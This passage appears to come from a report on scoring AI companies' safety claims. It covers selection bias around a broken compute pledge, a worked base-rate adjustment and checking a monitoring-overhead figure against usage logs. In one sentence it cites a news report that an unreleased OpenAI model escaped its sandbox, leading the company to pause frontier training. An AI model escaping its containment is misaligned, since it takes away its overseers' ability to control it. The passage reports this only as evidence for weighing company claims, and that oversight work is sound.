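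Even that range assumes the case was drawn at random. This pledge is famous because it went wrong and the team broke up publicly soon after a boardroom fight. Reporters have much less reason to investigate a pledge that a company quietly keeps. But other broken pledges may have stayed secret because nobody resigned over them. The bias could therefore run in either direction, and nobody has a list of comparable pledges to estimate it from.

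The case is also a poor guide to claims about current headcounts, because a false headcount is easier to expose than a false compute share, and the company can't excuse it as a promise it meant to keep.

OpenAI's failed pledge should affect how raters score its newer claims. For example, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If a rater starts with ten imaginary cases, three of them false, and adds the failed pledge as a fourth false claim, the false-claim rate rises from 30 to 36 percent. The discounted score for a new unchecked claim by OpenAI falls from 0.56 to 0.51. For another company, the failed pledge should change the score even less.

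The overhead figure may be easier to corroborate than the pledge was, because OpenAI's embedded assessors are examining its monitoring systems. An assessor could compare the 20 percent with the usage logs if OpenAI gave it access.
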